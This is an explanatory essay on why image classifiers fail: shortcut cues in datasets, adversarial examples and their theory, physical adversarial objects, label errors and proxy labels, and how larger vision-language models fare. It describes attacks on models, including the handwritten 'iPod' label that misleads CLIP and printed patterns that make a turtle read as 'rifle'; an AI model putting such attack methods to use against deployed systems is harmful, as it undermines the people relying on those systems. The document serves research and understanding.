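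To compare how the classifiers reached their answers, the researchers divided each output score among the pixels that contributed to it. For the deep network, most of the score came from the horse and rider. For the older classifier, much of it came from a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, found in about a fifth of the horse images. When they erased the tag from one such image, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse.

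According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures had a watermark. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for years.

The older classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. The deep network recognised the wreck's outline, but it used plain blue borders to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had created these borders when they made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the edges. The team missed the problem when they looked through individual images, and found it only with a program that grouped the network's decisions by the pixels they relied on.

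Some cues are invisible to people, so checking a dataset by eye would not reveal them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines one example, the traces that cameras leave in images, which can correlate with what the pictures show in large general-purpose training datasets.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Medical images contain many possible shortcuts because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and for more than 99.9%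 from NIH. The labels that mark the left or right side of the body provided part of the evidence.

Their measure of performance was the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image, and counts ties as half, therefore has an AUC of about

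0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues found that ranking chest X-rays from two hospitals by each hospital's pneumonia rate alone detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

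Being able to identify the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model used this information, so the researchers tested this more directly. They put together training sets that all had a 5% pneumonia rate but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on its own test images and worse in Indiana, as one would expect if it used the hospital as a cue.

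Traces of earlier medical decisions can also mislead a classifier. Dermatologists mark the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so a model can learn to detect cancer from the ink. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists this case along with chest drains and the make of the MRI scanner. A chest drain is a treatment, so it appears only after a doctor has found the problem that the model is supposed to detect.

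Developers quickly built many such detectors during the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems for chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They attribute this to how developers gathered the training images, which created nearly ideal conditions for models to learn shortcuts. They also warn that testing on outside data is not sufficient, because a model will still pass if the same misleading cue is present at the new hospital.

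Models for CT scans, which show cross-sections of the body, had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one earlier study that had tested its model on an independent dataset. That model's accuracy dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% on the independent data.

More careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each detect one kind of irrelevant difference, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists. Three datasets compiled by medical professionals had neither shortcut, though these checks could not rule out others. A review one year into the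 pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Damaged buildings seen from above

A model can score well by relying on the wrong cue, as a study of satellite images shows. Relief organisations compare images from before and after a disaster to find damaged buildings. Damage usually occurs in clusters, so the state of a building's neighbours is a good guide to its own. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine current models rely on the building itself or on its surroundings.

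The test images came from xBD, a standard collection of satellite pictures taken before and after disasters. The models were right 94% to 96% of the time when at least three quarters of a building's neighbours had the same level of damage as the building itself. But they missed between 32% and 50% of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Buildings that clearly differed from their neighbours made up only 3.6% of the test set, so these errors barely affected the overall scores. The model with the best overall score ranked fifth on these buildings.

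An isolated damaged building might simply be harder to recognise. To check this, the researchers cut buildings out of their images, pasted them into vacant spots elsewhere without changing the buildings' pixels, and tested seven of the models on the results. After disasters other than floods, the models labelled 73% to 87% of intact buildings as damaged when these were placed among heavily damaged ones. They recognised only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings moved to an intact neighbourhood. Even with no building at the centre, the models reported damage at 56% to 89% of sites with damaged surroundings.

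Guo and colleagues also trained a model that received only the building and a narrow rim around it. Moving a building hardly affected this model, which called 4% to 5% of the moved intact buildings damaged. Yet it missed 38% to 46% of the real destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones, far more than it missed in destroyed neighbourhoods. The shortcut therefore explains only part of the problem. Isolated damage is also rare in the training data, and it may look different because less debris surrounds it.

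This matters most where isolated damage is common. Excluding floods, 10% of damaged buildings in xBD had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. Guo and colleagues note that missile and artillery strikes also leave damaged buildings in intact streets, so a model that scores well on disaster images could miss many of those buildings.

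Floods are treated separately because the labels count a building surrounded by water as damaged even if its walls and roof look intact. A model that judges a building by its surroundings is using a shortcut after an earthquake, but after a flood it is following the definition, because the surroundings are part of what the label means.

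## What do adversarial examples show about machine representations?

A copyright tag or a hospital's side marker gets into a dataset by accident, and people discover it by chance. Researchers can also look for a model's weaknesses deliberately with adversarial examples, such as pictures altered slightly to mislead the model. Because the picture stays nearly the same, it shows directly whether the model and a person respond to the same things.

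### A small change and a new label

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the model's label for it. If d is a list of changes to those numbers, then x + d is an adversarial example when

size(d) ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The researcher chooses ε (epsilon), the limit on the size of the change. Size usually means the largest change to any single value, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in its range. Another common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows larger changes to a few pixels if the rest hardly change.

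If d changed an image of a cat into an image of a dog, the new label would be correct. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) therefore adds to the formula the condition that a human would still classify the altered input correctly. Keeping ε small makes this likely in practice.

The best-known adversarial examples come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the network AlexNet had labelled correctly, including one of a school bus, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. All the altered pictures in their figure were labelled "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of its 255 steps. The team chose the examples at random and found such a change for every image they tried.

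Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead a network. On handwritten digits, the chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero. Noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable for people, yet the network still labelled half of them correctly. Some of the altered digits also misled networks that had not been used to find the changes. A smaller network mislabelled 20% of the digits altered to mislead another network, while slightly stronger random noise caused no errors. The weaknesses therefore depended partly on the data or the training method, and not only on one network's weights.

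### How tiny changes add up

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the picture "tank". One picture scores +40.

Now change every pixel by a single step out of 255, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by

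10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100

The new score is −60, so the picture is no longer classified as a "tank", although nobody would notice a difference of one step. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. With four pixels, even the best-chosen changes would move it by only 0.04.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In a linear model, the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Larger pictures have more inputs, so the total effect grows even if ε stays the same. In one test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%.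 Changing the pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The sum above explains why a simple model with many inputs is fragile, but deep networks seem to need a further explanation.

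### Defects, or patterns that people can't see?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as defects that a better model would not have, caused for instance by too little training data or the huge number of possible images.

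They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other, and let E stand for the average over the data. A feature is useful if

E[ y × g(x) ] > 0

and it is robust if this still holds after the most damaging change allowed:

E[ min over d of y × g(x + d) ] > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for tanks and −0.3 for everything else, and an invisible change to an image can shift it by 0.5 either way. The feature is useful for telling tanks from other things, but it isn't robust, because an attacker can push an average tank's value down to −0.2. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't discourage a model from relying on such a feature.

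To test whether features like this exist in real photographs, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered every training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, and then relabelled the picture to match the network's wrong answer. In one version, they labelled every bird "cat" and every cat "deer". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

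The new network labelled 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The figure was 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 95.3% with ordinary training. If the invisible changes had been meaningless, the network should have learned to label birds "cat" instead. It could only have learned to recognise normal cats from the changes that had made birds into "cats", so these changes must have contained something that real cat pictures also contain.

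*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found a flaw in the version with random labels. The search for a change can also add faint traces of ordinary, visible features, which a model can learn from. In Goh's test, these features accounted for at least 23.5 points of the model's 88% accuracy. The version that turned all birds into "cats" does not have this problem because its visible features consistently point to the wrong label.

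Nakkiran (2019) gave a more serious reply in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for changes that would mislead one network but not ten others trained the same way from different random starting weights. These changes misled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes found by the standard method misled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the changes from this search, the resulting network got only 2.5% of normal photographs right, because it had learned, for example, to call birds cats.

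Nakkiran also trained a network on squares that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network was robust early in training, but once it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of half a percent of the range from black to white could flip nearly every answer. So label errors can create adversarial examples even in data that contain no hidden patterns.

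*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that some adversarial examples are bugs. It explains that the team originally meant only that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a model without bugs could still use fragile features.

Later work mostly supports this compromise. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested whether changes made to fool one network also affected four others with different starting weights. When they allowed only very small changes, many of the successful ones affected only the network under attack. With larger changes, most of the successful ones altered features that all the networks used. The paper also weakens Ilyas and colleagues' original finding that ordinary training on a dataset meant to contain only robust features produces a fairly robust model. When Crawford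 and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, that model's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a model trained on adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A model that relies heavily on whiskers is using a real feature of the cat, but one that is easy to alter.

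Another proposal is that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker could exploit this interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that reducing superposition in toy models made them more robust, and that making them more robust reduced superposition. In a real image network, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition. They also note that researchers still disagree about the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

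I put the most weight on the mislabelling experiment, because it is hard to explain unless models learn at least some predictive patterns that people miss.

 Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a stop sign detector may really respond to some unnamed property S looks less far-fetched in this light.

### How robust are current models?

The usual yardstick is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of automated attacks on every model. A model's score is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust models listed there with the best ordinary ones. Most of the robust models owe their scores to adversarial training, which means training on altered pictures. These are the leading entries on three collections:

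| Collection | Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the leading model misclassifies about 38 of every 100 images under attack and about 21 without an attack, so the attack adds about 17 errors. On unaltered images, the robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, so these scores may lag behind the best unpublished or unsubmitted models.

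Increasing training data or model size alone helps with milder problems. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models on noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. None of these tests searched for the worst possible change to each pixel, so they don't show how the models would do on the leaderboard.

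### Would people make the same mistakes?

Adversarial examples seem to show that machines and people perceive things very differently, but part of that difference may come from how researchers test people. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) makes this case with sound. An earlier team had distorted spoken commands until no listener could write them down, although a speech-recognition program still recognized them. Lepori and Firestone made clips by the same method but set easier tasks, in five online experiments with 100 recruits each. People could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards. They could also complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums that they heard only in distorted form, so they had evidently taken in more than they could write down.

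There is similar evidence for pictures. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had misled a machine and asked them to guess its answer from a choice of labels, and people did better than chance. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, and the viewers more often made the mistakes the alterations were meant to cause. Human vision seems to be vulnerable to some of the same alterations when people have so little time to look.

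But people can guess a machine's answer without agreeing with it. For example, someone can match yellow and black stripes to "school bus" without believing that the picture shows a bus. A fairer test would give people and models the same choice of labels and ask both what the picture shows.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other viewers 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures weren't meaningless. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time.

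In that last result, average agreement across the models had to be about 50%, because when two models give opposite answers, every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The result is still informative because no model did clearly better than its rivals, which one could have done if its categories had matched people's. A more useful comparison comes from 17 other robust models that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Models with higher robustness scores did not agree with people more often.

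So easier tests do shrink the apparent difference, but a substantial one remains even when people and models answer the same question.

### Words inside the picture

Vision-language models can also be fooled by visible changes. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and their model CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had read the word correctly. Words in its training pictures probably often matched the captions, as they do on shop signs and packaging, so text was a good cue for what a picture showed. A person would also read the label, but would know that it doesn't change what the object is.

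People can see why a model labeled the apple "iPod", but not why one labeled the bus an ostrich. Both pictures mislead a model through a cue that is not part of the object.

### From image files to real objects

An attacker without access to the image file can only change the photographed object, which is harder because the camera may record it from any angle and in any light. Changes made for one flat image often stop working when the viewpoint shifts, which once suggested that real systems might be safe.

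Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that a physical object can mislead a classifier from many viewpoints. They designed surface patterns to work across many simulated views rather than one, and printed them on solid objects. In 100 photographs of a printed turtle from different viewpoints, a classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and "baseball" in 10. Without the patterns, the classifier recognised both objects every time. A person looking at the turtle photographs would still see a turtle, which is why some people regard human operators as a fail-safe.

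Movement therefore offers only partial protection. When the researchers filmed the turtle and ran the classifier on every frame, it consistently labelled the turtle "rifle". However, this result comes from two small objects and one classifier, whose inner workings the researchers knew completely. They also found that a pattern generally has to be more conspicuous to fool the classifier from a wider range of views.

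A success rate measured on a turtle can't be used to predict whether a similar attack would succeed or fail against a sensor on an aircraft or satellite. A pickup truck covers so few pixels in a satellite image that most of the detail in a surface pattern would disappear. Haze and distance change the colours, and a thermal camera does not record paint colours at all.

Whether an adversarial example exploits a bug or a feature also seems to affect how well it survives small changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and colour shifts to altered pictures. These variations restored the original label in 86% of cases where the alteration exploited a quirk of one network, but pictures altered by the standard method kept the false label in 95% of cases. A moving camera produces similar variations, so it would probably remove many of the errors that come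 from quirks and leave those that come from features which models share.

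## What happens when the label itself misses the meaning?

Even if a model uses no shortcuts and nobody tampers with its inputs, it can still be wrong about the world if its labels are wrong. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 photographs of trucks and mistakes pipes for gun barrels in 60 of them. A model that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100% on a test against these labels, while a model that recognises guns perfectly scores 94%. A developer who trusts the test would therefore choose the worse model.

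### Mistakes in standard test sets

Label errors are common even in the test sets that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in two very large test sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only what the program had flagged.

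Of the 50,000 images that researchers use to test ImageNet models, 2,916 (5.8%) had label errors. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives two examples, a warplane labelled "projectile" and a digital watch labelled "stopwatch". Errors like these have an obvious correction, but only about half of the 2,916 did. For the rest, most of the workers who reviewed them saw both the original label and the suggested one in the picture, or most saw neither, or no answer won a majority.

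Label errors also follow patterns. Northcutt and colleagues point out that an annotator is more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A model can learn these patterns from the training labels, and larger models did this more. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. There were too few such images to change the overall ranking of the models.

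A newer study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found about twice as many errors. Seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images, and the study concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. EVA-02, the model that scored best on the old labels, was right about 97% of the time on images that had one correct label and whose old label matched it. It was right only 36% of the time on images whose old label was wrong.

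Those images may be harder, but a comparison with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, suggests that this is only part of the reason. GPT-5.4 scored lower than EVA-02 overall (78% against 91% on the new labels) but higher on the mislabelled images, at 46%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the annotators could see other AI models' suggestions while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards answers such models give.

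Other test sets, including ObjectNet, the collection of objects in unusual positions, use ImageNet's categories. Volkov and colleagues estimate that labels in six of these sets are wrong 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as in ImageNet, based on how often two very different models agreed with each other and contradicted the label. This estimate is less reliable than the 12% figure because some of the sets consist of deliberately difficult pictures, on which two models are more likely to make the same mistake.

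### Pictures with several right answers

ImageNet gives each test picture exactly one label, usually taken from the search query that found the picture. But a third of the pictures show objects from more than one ImageNet category. One picture labelled "barbershop" also contains a television and a vase. A single object can also fit two categories, because ImageNet has one for mushrooms and another for agarics, which are a kind of mushroom. Another 3.8% of the pictures show nothing from any ImageNet category.

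The annotators had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and looking harder at the pictures does not settle such questions. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but they had to keep revising them as new cases came up. At first they asked for every visible object, but the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Earlier studies had found several valid labels in only 11% to 22% of the images, and the difference comes largely from how thoroughly people looked.

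Even specialists find some categories hard to tell apart. ImageNet has separate categories for the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, two desert snakes that look almost identical to most people. The team corrected one picture's label from viper to sidewinder after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so part of the evidence came from outside the image. Asking more people might not have helped, because a majority vote removes random errors but keeps any mistake that most voters share.

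Disagreement also limits what a test can measure. If specialists split 70 to 30 over a set of indistinguishable photographs, no model can match more than 70% of their individual labels. The score doesn't show whether the other 30% are the model's mistakes or the specialists'.

### Categories that no photograph shows

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, whose names come from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. Of these categories, 2,832 were for people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew attention to labels such as "failure, loser" for a child in sunglasses and "snob" for a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat. A photograph can't show whether a sleeping passenger is a snob, so a sharper image would not help here as it would in telling a warplane from a projectile.

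Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on these categories and let the public upload portraits to it. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reported the objection that this gave a false impression of ImageNet, which researchers mostly use to recognize objects. The objection is fair for the popular 1,000-category version, whose only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, but weaker for models trained on the full collection.

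ImageNet's creators were already reviewing the categories for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019) reports that twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of them as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily each word brings a picture to mind. Only 158 averaged 4 or more, and the team recommended against training models on the rest.

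One of their experiments shows why accuracy can't reveal this problem. They trained a network to sort photographs into 143 of the inoffensive categories, where guessing would be right 0.7% of the time. The network was right 64% of the time for categories rated 4 or higher and 53% for the others. It reached 89% for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, even though no such person was photographed. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, and the annotators had accepted them. Yang and colleagues point out that search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures for any word. A search for Bahamians, for example, returns people in traditional costume, so a model can score well by learning to recognise the costume, even though a person's face doesn't show their nationality.

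The 2021 release of ImageNet kept only the 158 categories. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan to remove images but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that "friend" and "stranger" remained, though both depend on a relationship that the picture does not show. More than 25,000 images from the old version also remained under different labels. Of 65 models in a public library that were trained on the full collection, only one used the new version, although 20 of them came out after its release.

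### When spending stands for sickness

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rating they used is also flawed. "Daughter" received a perfect 5.0, probably because people easily picture a daughter they know, yet a photograph of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. The team used what people can imagine as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what a photograph can show. Whether a measure captures the concept it names is a question of construct validity. A model trained on a proxy learns to predict the proxy rather than the concept itself.

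The best-known case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. Tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The program was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, since insurance records contain costs and sicker people generally cost more.

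The program predicted costs well. Among patients with the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers link to poorer access to care and lower trust in it. If the program had selected equally sick patients from both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

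The developers had already excluded race from the program's inputs, so removing it could not solve the problem. More data would not have helped either. For a patient with record x, a perfectly trained model predicts the average cost of patients with that record, E[cost | x], but the hospital wants their average need, E[need | x]. Extra data bring the model's predictions closer to E[cost | x] but do not change the difference between E[cost | x] and E[need | x].

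To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and compared the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
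| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the quantity in its own label, and accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one label. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

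The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But the main finding does not rest on this count alone, because blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### Labels that go out of date

A label can be correct when someone writes it and become false later, even though the image hasn't changed. The photographs in ImageNet's "president" category show American presidents such as George W. Bush, as Luccioni and Crawford observe, and all of them now belong under the separate category "ex-president".

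Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of ageing in *When Benchmarks Age*. They took five popular collections of factual questions used to test language models, picked out the questions whose answers change over time, and looked up the current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched. One collection still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection. These figures are approximate, because a program looked up the current answers and human checkers found it right only about 90% of the time.

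Old information can also mislead a model while it is in use. One of the collections supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, one model's answers agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the stored answers. With the passages, they agreed with current facts 12.2 points less often.

Image labels can also go out of date. Suppose an annotator correctly labels a building "barracks", and it later becomes a school. If it looks the same from above, a model will still classify it as barracks, and a test against the old label will count this as correct. If a playground has been added and a model classifies the building as a school, the test will count that as an error. Only someone who checks the building again can find out whether the label is still correct.

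### Digging at night

The same observation can also mean different things in different places. *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, an article in Just Security by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of people digging beside a road at night. A military system might treat this as a sign that insurgents are planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews often work at night because it is cooler.

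The chance that a night dig involves a bomb depends heavily on how often road crews work at night. Suppose that in each of two regions, 10 of every 1,000 roadside digs are for bombs, and 8 of those 10 happen at night. If road crews in the first region do 20 of the other 990 digs at night, then 8 of the 28 night digs involve a bomb, or 29%. If crews in the second region do 600 at night, the share is 8 of 608, or 1.3%. The images could look the same in both regions, but a system developed in the first would greatly overestimate the chance of a bomb in the second. Even in the first region, most night digs would be road repairs.

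Holland Michel argues that a computer has not failed in such a case, because it did what its developers built it to do, and that the error belongs to the people who act on its output. His report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, concludes that users must be able to judge a system's built-in assumptions against the situation in front of them. An analyst who knows the region and sees the output "person digging" can still think of road crews, but may not if the output is "planting a bomb" because annotators from elsewhere gave the training videos that label.

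## Have larger models and vision-language models closed the gap?

Many of the failures described so far come from image classifiers trained on about a million labelled photographs or fewer. Newer models are often far larger, some have learned from hundreds of millions of images, and vision-language models also learn from text. These changes have narrowed the gap between machine and human vision, and a few well-known failures have almost disappeared. But the best models tested in late 2026 still made many mistakes on pictures that ordinary adults find easy.

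### A cat with an elephant's skin

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. To find out whether neural networks do the same, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories, and the researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias measures which cue won:

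shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50's top label for the cat was "Indian elephant".

Texture is a legitimate cue, unlike a copyright tag, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. It was also nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures. The researchers tested a network that could only examine patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five labels still included the correct one for 70.0% of the test pictures, so ordinary training gave networks little reason to learn shape.

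The preference for texture came more from the training pictures than from the network's design. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these pictures, had a shape bias of 81%.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) objects that the test pictures seem to contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture also fills the background. ResNet-50 favoured texture less as the background got closer to plain white, so the exact percentages depend on how the pictures are made. But people shown the same pictures nearly always chose the shape, so the objection does not explain the difference between people and networks.

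### Familiar objects in unfamiliar photographs

Two other collections, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, tested networks on unaltered photographs. ObjectNet, on which the networks of D'Amour and colleagues did so badly, shows objects in unusual positions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a standard network had misclassified them.

Training on images and text together greatly improved accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP, the model that later classified an apple as an iPod, with an older network that had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 76.2%. On ObjectNet the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. On ImageNet-A the older network scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 77.1%. The older network's ImageNet-A score is low partly because the test's makers used a very similar network to select the pictures. ObjectNet's pictures were not selected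 this way, and CLIP still scored about 40 percentage points higher on them.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The size of the training collection mattered most, and several of the best models had trained on 14 million to 940 million images. However, the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

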